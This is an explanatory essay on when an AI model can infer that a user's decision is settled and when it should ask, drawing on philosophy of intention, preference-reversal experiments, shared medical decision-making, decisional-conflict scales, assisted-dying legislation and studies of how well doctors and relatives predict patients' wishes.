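# When an AI assistant should infer a user's settled stance and when it should ask

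## What does it mean for a person's stance to be settled?

Some people who bring a decision to an AI assistant have made up their minds and want help carrying it out, others are still choosing, and a few have barely begun to think about it. The assistant, usually a language model with a few sentences to go on, can infer where the user stands and act on that guess, or it can ask a clarifying question, one whose answer could change what it does next. Doctors have faced the same choice for much longer, and much of what we know about it comes from medicine and the psychology of decisions.

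A user writes, "I've decided to resign. Write the letter to my manager." Before writing, the assistant has to guess details such as the last working day, whether to give a reason, and how warm to be towards the manager, who may be a friend or the reason the user is leaving. The user can usually fix a wrong guess about these with an edit. The assistant also has to guess whether the decision is settled. The same message could come from someone who decided in March, talked it over at home and signed a contract with another employer, or from someone who walked out of a bad meeting twenty minutes ago and wants to see what such a letter would look like.

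A stance is where a person stands on a question of what to do or believe. A preference is narrower, a comparison between options, such as favoring one job over another. Values are more basic. *Clarifying Values* (2021), a review of methods that help patients sort out their priorities, defines them broadly as whatever matters to a person and bears on the decision. It is possible to know someone's values without knowing their stance. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 adult patients in family practices, living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both had a median importance of 10 out of 10, so the ratings could not show which treatment patients would choose when the two aims conflicted. A commitment is a decision or principle that a person means to keep to in later choices.

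A user's stance on resigning can be settled, leaning, ambivalent or unformed. A user with a settled stance has decided and does not mean to reconsider without new reason. A user who is leaning expects to resign, but a good conversation with their manager tomorrow might change that. An ambivalent user has real reasons on both sides, such as a pension and a bullying colleague, and has not decided. A user with an unformed stance has feelings about the job but no view yet about leaving it.

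The boundaries between settled and unsettled stances are blurry, and people can cross them in an afternoon. How strongly someone feels is separate from whether their stance is settled. An ambivalent person can be in turmoil, while someone who has decided to leave a job may be a little sad and mostly thinking about the notice period. A settled stance can also be wrong, since people often settle questions badly.

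### Why people close questions

One common approach in philosophy explains an intention as some combination of desire and belief. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats it as a distinct state that forms part of a plan. Intending differs from wanting in how it affects further thinking. A person can want to see a film all evening and still keep wondering whether to go, because "desire settles nothing", as Facundo Alonso writes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (2024). Someone who intends to go has stopped considering whether to and started working out how.

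Bratman's later paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Deliberation takes time, and there is often little of it at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has settled on it, the intention poses the problem of how to get to the airport and also rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see an old friend then. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed against cost without reconsidering whether to fly home on Sunday.

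Someone who has settled on resigning still has to decide when their last day will be, whom to tell first and what the letter should mention. Asking for a resignation letter is a typical step in working out such a plan, so the request is some evidence that the person has one.

Decisions need some stability. Bratman makes non-reconsideration the default and then asks what should disturb it. People have to reconsider a plan when they learn that it is impossible, but not when they learn of another reason in its favour. Between these cases are what he calls prima facie triggers of reconsideration. For example, someone who chose the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hears on the way that a string quartet is playing too. Bratman argues that the person often should not reconsider, even where doing so would lead to a different choice. Reconsidering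 takes time, and the person has already adjusted other plans to fit the decision, so each alternative needs checking against all of them. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if the gain from switching outweighs the burden of reconsidering.

Nobody can work out every time whether reconsidering a plan is worth the trouble, so people rely on habits of reconsideration, which are reasonable if they serve the person well over the long run. Rarely reopening plans, such as a lunch date with a friend, also makes a person someone others want to plan with. But Bratman holds that people must reconsider when a change of plan would obviously be worth the trouble and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement.

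In the letter example, a bare "Are you sure?" gives the user no new information. On this account, a settled user whose beliefs and desires haven't changed has no reason to reconsider, so the question only puts them to the trouble of doing so. But if the user mentioned earlier in the conversation that a bonus is due in three weeks, pointing out that the letter would forfeit it is a trigger in Bratman's sense, and the user can judge whether it is a good enough reason to stop. This objection to asking doesn't apply when the user is leaning, ambivalent or unformed, because they have not yet made a decision that the question could reopen.

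Philosophers dispute how much authority a past decision has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem of bootstrapping, which is that if deciding to do something added a reason for doing it, a foolish decision could help justify itself. Bratman therefore denies that an intention is one more reason. He argues that it shapes which options people consider, and that its authority rests on the usefulness of planning in general. Critics reply that this gives people good reason to keep a habit that will sometimes lead them to act against the balance of reasons. Others worry that resisting reconsideration could make a person unresponsive to new moral reasons. These objections bear on whether the user should stick to the decision. They matter less to an assistant working out what kind of help the user wants, because even a bad decision changes which question the user is asking.

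People also say "I've decided" about decisions they hold with very different firmness. Alonso separates intentions that rest on reasons from intentions that a person simply finds themselves with, such as an intention to doodle idly in a coffee shop. The doodler really does intend to doodle, but almost any reason to stop is enough, such as a pleasant neighbour walking in. If an obnoxious neighbour walks in and doodling becomes a way to avoid him, the doodler is harder to interrupt, and a spouse who wants to leave may have to wait. Commitment, for Alonso, is firmer than intention and survives some of the contrary reasons that would end a mere intention. The user fresh from a bad meeting may really intend to resign, yet drop that intention after a phone call.

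### Preferences that form when someone asks

Bratman's account starts with a person who has already decided. Psychologists have spent decades studying the stage before a decision, and their findings cast doubt on whether a person always has a preference for others to infer. Baruch Fischhoff raised this doubt in the title of his 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?"

The classic evidence is an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Gamblers saw pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. The two are worth the same on average:

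- safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips
- long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

When people chose between a safer bet and a long shot, they split about evenly. When they were asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, most put a higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Which bet they preferred depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price.

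Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They worked from a list of thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters did eliminate them, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Few people make a decision like resigning from a job often enough to learn from it in the same way.

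People pay more attention to amounts of money when they set a price, and to whatever makes a good reason when they choose, which explains much of why their preferences reverse. When the prizes were things like a week of free films or a dinner for two instead of cash, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference on the spot. He limits this claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, careers and surgical treatments. Moral judgements seem to reverse too. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) found the same kind of reversal when people judged how ethical a treatment was.

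Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein drew out the practical danger in *Knowing What You Want* (1988). When people do not know what they want, the procedure for finding out can shape the answer, by hinting at a correct response or by making a vague opinion look clear. In their phrase, "the method becomes the message". (How much the wording of an assistant's question matters is the subject of a later section.)

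A person's stance can be settled despite these experimental findings. The participants mostly answered questions they had no reason to have thought about before, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has spent six months deciding to leave a job. Slovic explains where preferences come from, and Bratman describes what happens once a person stops deliberating, so a stance can be settled even if the preference under it formed in a single conversation, with a persuasive friend doing most of the framing. If an assistant then asked again in different words and got a different answer, it would have no particular reason to think the second answer was truer.

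A guess about a user's stance can be right or wrong only if the user has one. A settled user has a stance for the guess to match, and a leaning user has at least a direction. If the stance is unformed, the guess has nothing to match, however much the assistant knows about the user. If the assistant then writes a polite letter that is ready to send, the letter may end up determining the decision it was supposed to carry out. Asking isn't neutral in that case either, because the question helps form the answer. Slovic quotes a related proposal he made with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, that people who design surveys about the environment should work as architects of values and stop thinking of themselves as archaeologists.

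### Why medicine studied this first

Many illnesses have more than one reasonable treatment, each with its own risks, benefits and side effects, so an accurate diagnosis isn't enough to choose between them. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer. She dreaded surgery but didn't say so, and had a mastectomy on her doctor's advice. The operation went well, but she intensely regretted it after talking to a friend with the same cancer, who had chosen hormone therapy to slow it down because she expected to die of something else first. The hospital had made no medical mistake, so nobody looked into what had gone wrong. To her doctor, Susan must have looked like a patient who had agreed. In the terms above, her stance was probably unformed, because she had never weighed the alternative.

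In England in 2010, the rate at which patients with stable angina received a procedure to open their coronary arteries varied nearly tenfold across 152 local health authorities. Mulley and colleagues trace such differences mainly to uncertainty about what treatments do and what patients want. When doctors are unsure of either, the local supply of equipment and specialists seems to strongly influence the decision.

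Shared decision-making developed around choices of this kind. A doctor who knows the options and a patient who knows their own priorities decide together. Mulley and colleagues break the process into three conversations. In "team talk", the doctor explains that there is a choice and that the best option depends on the patient's priorities. In "option talk", the doctor goes through the treatments, including doing nothing for now, and watches how the patient reacts. The doctor opens "decision talk" by asking whether the patient feels ready to decide or to hear a recommendation. If a well-informed patient announces a choice that fits their stated priorities, the doctor supports it without probing further. If the choice seems to clash with those priorities, the doctor says so and they go back to the options.

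When a patient asks for a recommendation, the doctor should give one based on an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. This assumes there is something the patient would choose. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose argument Slovic reports, doubted that shared decision-making could rest on this assumption. If preferences form while the doctor is informing the patient and framing the options, then the doctor is helping to create the preference that everyone is supposed to respect. MacLean thought doctors should accept this role consciously, avoid dominating the patient, and expect more back-and-forth than consent usually takes, but he offered no simple rules for doing so.

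An assistant faces the same problem as the clinician but has less information. It cannot examine users or see how they react, and it may know nothing about them beyond the current message. It also receives nearly the same sentence from many people, in all four states, so its way of responding acts as a policy for all of them, whereas a doctor can adjust to each patient. "Do you feel ready to make a decision?" is also an ordinary question in a medical consultation, but a user who asks for a resignation letter has given an instruction and may reasonably feel that they did not ask for a consultation.

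## What shows that a stance is settled, and does it last?

Doctors and lawyers often have to establish whether a person really means a decision, and they have developed several tests to help. These tests measure whether the person is able to decide, how comfortable they feel with the decision, or how long a wish has lasted, but none directly measures whether a stance is settled. An assistant with only one message to read can't run most of them, but they show what sort of evidence to look for.

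### The ability to decide

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed the most influential account of decision-making capacity, which identifies four abilities: expressing a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, and reasoning with it. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a review of instruments that clinicians might use when someone requests assisted suicide, describes how interviewers test these abilities. To test understanding, they usually check that the patient can follow information about their illness, the possible treatments, and the risks and benefits. Some also check that the patient knows they can refuse. To test reasoning, interviewers assess whether the patient can compare options consistently and work out how each would affect their own life.

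Appreciation is harder to define. Some instruments test whether patients acknowledge their illness and its treatments, some test whether they can foresee the consequences of their decision, and several test both. Grisso and Appelbaum had in mind people whose emotional state or cognitive deficits make them "fail to accept the relevance of their disorders" to their own circumstances. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, shows how this differs from understanding. A depressed patient may accurately recite the consequences of refusing treatment and still not connect them with their own future. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons English judges gave in capacity cases into nine main categories. Appreciation was the largest, although the drafters of the Mental Capacity Act had deliberately left the word out.

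Having capacity is different from having a settled stance. A user who can't decide whether to keep a job for the pension or leave to get away from a bullying colleague can have all four abilities. Someone in a manic episode can be completely decided about resigning and have no real grasp of what life without a salary would be like. Of the four abilities, expressing a choice is the closest to settledness, because a doctor can't act on the answer of a patient who says yes at ten o'clock and no at eleven. The Swedish psychiatrists in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* counted making and communicating a stable choice as part of capacity.

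Appreciation also shows where a firm stance is fragile. Suppose a user knows that people who resign before March lose their bonus, but feels sure that the company will make an exception. The user considers the decision settled, but an email from payroll ruling out an exception could make them reconsider.

### The feeling of having decided

The Decisional Conflict Scale, which Annette O'Connor published in 1995, measures how people feel about a decision they face. According to *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, the most widely used version has 16 statements in five groups, and people rate how far they agree with each statement. *Age and race/ethnicity differences in decisional conflict in women*, a study of breast cancer patients, describes the groups. Four cover whether people know the options and their risks, are clear about what matters most to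 them, have enough advice and are free of pressure, and feel sure. The fifth covers the quality of the decision itself. *Exploring the Mediating Role of Decisional Conflict* quotes typical statements such as "I am clear about the best choice for me" and "I feel I have made an informed choice".

Each answer scores from 0 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree", and researchers convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

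score = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25

Someone who answers "agree" throughout scores 25, and someone who answers "neither agree nor disagree" throughout scores 50. *Please listen to me*, a study of older people's housing decisions, gives the usual interpretation, which is that people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decision, while people who score above 37.5 tend to delay it or feel unsure about acting. A score of 37.5 is an average answer halfway between "agree" and neutral, so a person can score above that without disagreeing with any statement. The scale separates people who decide from people who delay with effect sizes of 0.4 to 0.8, which leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups.

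Formal agreement doesn't guarantee a low score. In *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, 45 patients completed the whole scale when they gave consent. Their scores averaged 27, close to the comfortable range, but ran from 0 to 75. The patients scored worst on the statements about feeling sure.

The scale can mislead in both directions. A user who has firmly decided to leave a job against their whole family's wishes will appear conflicted on the questions about support and pressure. Susan, the patient who regretted her mastectomy, might well have shown little conflict beforehand, because she didn't know how much she hadn't considered. How clear people feel also doesn't always match how well their choices fit their values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* tested an exercise that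 helps patients work out their priorities, within a program that sets out their treatment options. The exercise brought patients' choices closer to their values, but they felt no clearer about those values and no less conflicted.

The stage of decision making scale is a blunter measure, but it comes closer to measuring whether a stance is settled. Researchers planned to use it in *A decision aid to assist decisions on disclosure of mental health status*, a trial for people wondering whether to tell an employer about a mental illness. The scale is a single item with six answers, ranging from not having started to think about the choices to having decided and being unlikely to change one's mind. That is almost the same as the range from an unformed stance to a settled one. However, the scale depends entirely on asking people and on their being right about themselves.

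### What people say for and against change

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for ambivalent people, distinguish "change talk", in which a client speaks in favour of changing, from "sustain talk", in which the client speaks in favour of leaving things as they are. A user thinking about resigning might produce change talk such as "I'd sleep better", "I could find something else by June" or "I have to get out of there". Sustain talk might be "I'd miss the team" or "I'm terrible at interviews". Ambivalent people often use both in one sentence, such as "I can't face another year of this, but I'm four years off my pension."

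People who talk about making a change may be giving reasons for it or committing to it. "I'd be happier somewhere else" is a reason, while "I'm handing in my notice on Friday" is a commitment. Paul Amrhein and colleagues examined this difference in a 2003 study of counselling sessions with 84 drug users. The strength of clients' commitment language predicted how much they later abstained. Their statements of desire, ability, reasons and need predicted the strength of that language, but did not directly predict drug use.

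Arguments against change may be more informative than arguments for it. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Molly Magill and colleagues found that clients who argued more against changing ("sustain talk") did worse afterwards, while the amount they argued for it ("change talk"), taken alone, had no clear relation to the outcome. The correlation for sustain talk was modest, about −0.24, and these clients were trying to give up habits, which is harder than sending a letter. Even so, an assistant probably learns more from one volunteered "but I'd miss the team" than from a fourth complaint about the manager. But sustain talk doesn't always indicate ambivalence, since a user who gives only reasons to stay may have settled on staying.

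What clients say also depends on the counsellor. Magill and colleagues found more change talk where therapists used the recommended techniques, which are meant to elicit it. If a user says "yes, I really do need to leave" in reply to "It sounds as if you really need to leave", the reply is weaker evidence of a settled stance than the same words in an opening message.

### A settled wish in law

The UK Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* came close to becoming law. It would have allowed adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live to get help to end their lives if, among other conditions, they had "a clear, settled and informed wish" to do so. Its clauses on procedure set up a series of checks but do not fix how long a wish must last to count as settled.

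A doctor would first discuss the diagnosis, the treatments and palliative care with the patient. The patient would then sign a declaration before two witnesses. One of them, the coordinating doctor, would assess whether the wish was clear, settled and informed. At least seven days after that doctor's report, an independent doctor would assess the same thing separately. A panel would then decide whether it was also satisfied, normally after hearing from the patient. If it approved, the patient would wait another 14 days, or 48 hours if death seemed likely within a month, and sign a second declaration. The coordinating doctor would have to be satisfied about the wish again just before witnessing that declaration and when handing over the drug.

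That makes five checks and, ordinarily, about three weeks of compulsory waiting. But the patient could cancel at any time, with immediate effect, by telling the coordinating doctor or any doctor at their own practice in speech, in writing or in any other way they were known to communicate. Few decisions justify this much checking, but where one outcome is irreversible, it makes sense to require repeated evidence of a settled wish before going ahead and to let a single change of mind stop the process.

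Waiting periods can expose an impulse or a mood that lifts within three weeks. They help less when the wish has a lasting cause, such as long-term depression or continuing pressure from a relative. The bill therefore had separate tests for capacity and coercion, though the Royal College of Psychiatrists still thought it left too many questions unanswered about protecting people with mental illness. Repeated statements can also mislead, because a patient who has already told two doctors and a panel that they want to die may find it awkward to tell the next person they aren't sure.

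The House of Commons passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the House of Lords in April 2026. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards reintroduced it with three minor amendments, according to *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill resources* on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. On 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to the Associated Press's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). One MP who switched sides, Janet Daby, described nightmares about death and said she had not been "entirely comfortable" with her earlier position. Although her earlier vote was on the public record, it had left room for doubt.

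Jersey, a self-governing island in the Channel, took a different approach. The *Assisted Dying (Jersey) Law 2026* has an article on whether a person's decision is "voluntary, clearly expressed and settled". It has one reflection period of 14 days, according to *Historic day! Jersey's assisted dying law receives Royal Assent*, by the campaign group Humanists UK. Legislators who agreed that the wish should be settled evidently disagreed about how much time is needed to establish that it is.

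### How long preferences last

Much of the best evidence on stability comes from end-of-life care, because patients often record their wishes months or years before anyone acts on them. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), a review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older adults, and wishes to forgo a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

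Later evidence is less reassuring. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. Researchers asked these patients about their wishes two to seven times, over periods of up to six years. At least half of the patients changed a goal or preference in 10 of the studies, while most kept theirs throughout in the other 15.

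The reviews differ partly because of how they counted change. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after any change, so patients who answered more often had more chances to be counted. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra assessment, while neither the length of follow-up nor the gap between assessments made a clear difference. The reviewers conclude that infrequent questioning misses real changes. They cite a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood.

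They may be right, but some of the effect could be due to chance. Suppose that nobody changes their mind, but each time a researcher repeats the question, a slip or a passing mood has a one in ten chance of producing a different answer. After six repeats, 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, of the patients will appear to have changed their minds at least once. The number of patients who ever gave a different answer is therefore a poor guide to how many had reconsidered the decision.

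The review is more useful on which patients change their preferences. In one trial, patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Four studies tested whether change was linked to how accurately patients understood their prognosis, and three found that it was. Single studies linked change to hopelessness, depression and distress. Nine studies looked at age, and eight of those also looked at gender, but none linked either to change. So the patients most likely to change were often those who had no stance to begin with or who had based one on a mistaken belief, and their age or gender would not have identified them.

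People often have no stance. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that between 12% and 42% of older patients with several illnesses wanted no specific life-sustaining treatment or had not formed a preference, because nobody had explicitly discussed the alternatives with them. Preferences can also appear quickly. In *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions*, Boersma, Kortlever and colleagues (2020) surveyed 143 new patients before and after one visit to an orthopaedic surgeon. Beforehand, 38% had no preference about treatment. Afterwards every patient had one, and the share who preferred no treatment had risen from 2% to 17%. The researchers could not tell whether these were real preferences or what patients thought the surgeon wanted to hear, although the patients had answered privately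 on a tablet. A user who talks to an assistant just after such a visit would state a definite preference that may be only an hour old.

All this evidence needs some care when applied outside medicine. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research of this kind involved white older adults in North America or Europe. Many people in these studies were also answering questions about treatment they might never need, so they had less reason to make a firm decision than someone with a start date for a new job.

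### Binding a later self

People sometimes foresee that their stance will change and ask others to hold them to the earlier one. One example is the psychiatric self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. A person with an illness such as bipolar disorder writes it while well, telling clinicians to treat or admit them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. If the person then refuses, the clinicians have two firm, conflicting statements from the same person.

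Supporters argue that the directive is better evidence of what the person wants. Someone who has had several manic episodes knows what they do during them, such as emptying a savings account or walking out of a job, and knows that they will refuse help. They predicted the refusal, so it gives no new reason to set the directive aside. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom. They found that 82% endorsed such directives, most of them because their thinking became distorted when they were unwell.

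Opponents reply that the person who refuses is the one clinicians will restrain and medicate. People can learn something during an episode, or change their minds between episodes and forget to update the document. Somebody also has to decide that the episode has begun, and a clinician or relative may mistake ordinary anger for illness. In the survey by Gergel and colleagues, respondents who rejected the directives raised practical problems and human rights, and some defended the validity of their own thinking when unwell. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey, so the 82% may not hold for everyone with the diagnosis.

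Bratman's rule about when people must reconsider a plan makes an exception for people who have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. Someone who writes a self-binding directive has such a reason and has written it down, so the case for following the directive is strongest when they have lived through the situation before and later refuse in the way they predicted. The case is much weaker when a healthy person writes instructions for an illness they have never had, or when the person later gives a reason for refusing that they had not considered when they wrote the directive.

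Jersey's legislators gave more weight to how the person responds at the time. Under the Jersey law, a person whose request for an assisted death has passed through every assessment can waive the requirement to have capacity at the end. If they later lose capacity, the earlier request can still stand, but any refusal of the drugs or resistance to them stops the death. A self-binding directive, by contrast, exists to override that kind of resistance. The difference in rules is probably justified because death is irreversible, whereas a hospital can discharge someone it wrongly admitted.

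Ordinary users make small contracts of this kind. One might tell an assistant on Monday, "If I ask you late at night to help me write to my ex, don't." If the user asks at midnight on Thursday, the request is poor evidence that their stance has changed, because they predicted it. But if they explain that the ex's father has just died, they have a reason to write that they didn't anticipate on Monday.

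### What language models pick up

Research on whether language models notice indecision is mostly about health habits. It borrows from the transtheoretical model, which divides a change of habit into five stages: precontemplation, contemplation, preparation, action and maintenance. People in the contemplation stage are thinking about a change but have not decided to make it.

In 2024 Michelle Bak and Jessie Chin tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 on 25 scenarios covering five health topics at each of the five stages. The systems recognised when people had already decided and were preparing to act, and gave them suitable information. When people were in precontemplation or contemplation, the systems failed to recognise this and gave largely irrelevant information.

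Those systems are now several generations old, and their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still considered the problem open in late 2025. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change* (2025) describes models as good at capturing users' intentions but poor at recognising the motivation of people who are ambivalent or have no clear goal. To address this, it presents CounselLLM, a system for people undecided about their diet that draws on the stages of change and on motivational interviewing. The paper also warns that companies keep altering their commercial models, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce.

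Other researchers have had models label clients' speech in transcripts of motivational interviewing. *Chain-of-Interaction* (2024) had the models consider the counsellor's side of the exchange as well as the client's, which fits the point that an answer depends on the question before it. Labelling these transcripts is easier than an assistant's usual task, because the counsellor has spent the session drawing out both sides of the client's thinking. Someone who is torn about quitting may ask an assistant for a resignation letter without showing any ambivalence, and even a better model couldn't detect it from that request alone.

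### What a message can show

The most useful signs in a message are things the user has already done. Signing a contract with another employer, giving up a lease or telling a spouse all take effort, and people seldom do them while still choosing. Dates also help, because "since March" suggests that the user has kept to the decision through good days and bad, while "after what she said this morning" suggests that it is too recent to have been tested. A user who mentions the downsides of leaving and explains how they will manage has shown some appreciation, in Appelbaum and Grisso's sense. Conditions ("if they don't offer me the transfer"), reasons for the opposite choice and requests for reassurance suggest that the stance is still open.

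An assistant can't tell from a single message whether a wish will last another two weeks, whether someone is pressuring the user, or which options the user has never heard of. Saved conversations can supply some of the missing evidence. If the user talked in March about leaving and did so again in June, the assistant has a rough equivalent of repeated declarations without having put the user through an assessment.

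A confident tone is much weaker evidence, because unsettled people use it too. What matters is how much more often a sign comes from settled users than from others. Suppose that 60% of users who ask for a resignation letter have settled on leaving. Suppose also that 80% of the settled users write "I've decided", and so do 60% of the rest. And suppose that 30% of the settled users mention a signed contract elsewhere, against 3% of the rest. The chance that a user is settled, given each sign, is then:

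- "I've decided": (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 67%
- signed contract: (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.03) = 94%

The percentages are made up, but the first sign is probably common among unsettled users. Anyone who asks for a resignation letter has to write as if they were resigning. Some people write firmly about everything, and others feel firm only briefly, after a quarrel. A hesitant tone is no more reliable. "Sorry, I think I might need a resignation letter?" could easily come from someone who signed with another company last week and is embarrassed to ask a computer for help.

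## How accurately can other people, or software, predict what someone wants?

A spouse or a family doctor knows far more about a person than an assistant can learn from one message. How accurately they predict that person's wishes gives some idea of how well an assistant might do if it knew its users better. Most of the research concerns medical treatment and uses the same basic test. Researchers ask one person what they would want, ask someone else to guess the answer, and count how often the guess matches.

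A predictor's accuracy should be compared with the base rate, which is the share of people who give the most common answer. If 95% of people would refuse a certain treatment, someone who guesses "refuse" every time will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. A guess based on knowing the patient ought to be right more often than that.

### Doctors

*Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, the article about Susan's mastectomy, calls a doctor's wrong belief about what a patient wants a preference misdiagnosis. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' Preferences Matter*, the longer report behind that article, express the right treatment (T) as a function of two diagnoses:

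T = f(D_M, D_P)

D_M is the medical diagnosis, and D_P is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed.

A 2010 study by Lee and colleagues compared the priorities of breast cancer patients with what doctors believed those priorities were. Doctors believed that 71% of patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. They believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. No doctor thought that avoiding a prosthesis was important to women considering breast reconstruction, but 35% of those women said it was.

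These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they compare doctors as a group with patients as a group. None of them shows a doctor misjudging what a particular woman wanted. The third result is the share of doctors who held a view. If the 71% is also a share of doctors, it means that 71% of doctors named keeping the breast as a priority, not that doctors thought 71% of women did. Either way, the doctors had a poor general picture of what these patients cared about, though a doctor can still correct it by listening to each patient.

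Surgery for benign prostate disease relieves urinary symptoms but often causes sexual problems. In an observational study by Wagner and colleagues (1995), 40% fewer men preferred surgery once they understood this trade-off. Mulley and colleagues conclude that surgeons had badly overestimated how much their patients wanted relief. They add in a footnote that a randomised trial in 1997 found the same drop and a British trial in 2001 found more men choosing surgery, but that both trials were too small for their results to be statistically significant.

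A study of back pain is more persuasive because fully informed patients chose surgery less often for one condition and more often for another. Among patients with herniated discs, 32% of those who were fully informed chose surgery, compared with 47% of those who were not. Among patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, the figures were 39% and 29%. Both differences fit the medical evidence, since herniated discs usually get better without surgery and stenosis does not.

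Many of the men with prostate disease would have said beforehand that they wanted the operation, and a surgeon who recorded that would have been right about their stance. Mulley and colleagues still count such cases as misdiagnoses, because the surgeon is supposed to infer what a fully informed patient would choose. An assistant can make the same kind of mistake if it correctly infers that a user has settled on resigning this week, but the user would wait if they knew about the bonus.

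Medical need is also a poor guide to what people want. In a Canadian study, expert doctors used only medical information to identify candidates for joint replacement. After a standard conversation about the options and their outcomes, only 8% to 15% of those patients wanted the surgery.

Patients also differ in how much say they want. *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients* (Smits, Bryant and colleagues, 2014) cites a study by Degner and colleagues in which 22% of women with breast cancer wanted to make the treatment decision themselves, 44% wanted to share it with their doctor, and 34% wanted to leave it to the doctor. It also summarises several studies in which clinicians misjudged this preference in about 58% of cases. A clinician who assumed that every patient wanted to share the decision would have been right about 44% of the women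 in Degner's study, compared with the roughly 42% of cases that clinicians judged correctly. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients, but it gives no sign that clinicians' impressions of their patients made their judgments more accurate.

A recent study shows which patients a doctor is most likely to be out of step with. Graus, Broekman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of a decision aid for treatment decisions*, followed patients with metastatic pancreatic cancer at ten Dutch hospitals. Doctors recorded the treatment they favoured after the first consultation. Most patients then took a few days to think, and many used an online program that explained the options. In that program, 59 of them stated a preference, and for 37% of these it differed from the doctor's:

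| What the patient preferred | Patients | Doctor favoured something else |
|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX, an intensive chemotherapy | 27 | 2 (7%) |
| Gemcitabine with nab-paclitaxel, another chemotherapy | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Supportive care only | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The doctors were asked for their own advice, not for a guess at what the patient wanted, and some may have based that advice on an assumption that the patient wanted active treatment. Patients clearly suited only to supportive care were also unlikely to enter the study, and ten people is a very small group. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how badly doctors read their patients, but it does show that a doctor's advice would be a poor substitute for asking. The advice fitted nearly everyone who wanted the most intensive treatment and almost nobody who wanted none. Before the study, only 3% of the clinicians expected that patients would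 more often choose something other than the clinician's preference.

### Relatives

When patients cannot decide for themselves, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. In much of the United States, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake, and doctors must know whether to try to restart the heart if it stops. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers.

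Surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed by default. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

Accuracy varies widely around the average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) tabulates some of the same studies along with later ones. In one study, relatives correctly predicted what the person would want 71% of the time for severe dementia but only 36% of the time for a stroke. In another, relatives usually knew which values mattered to a person with cognitive impairment but underestimated their importance on 16 of 24 items.

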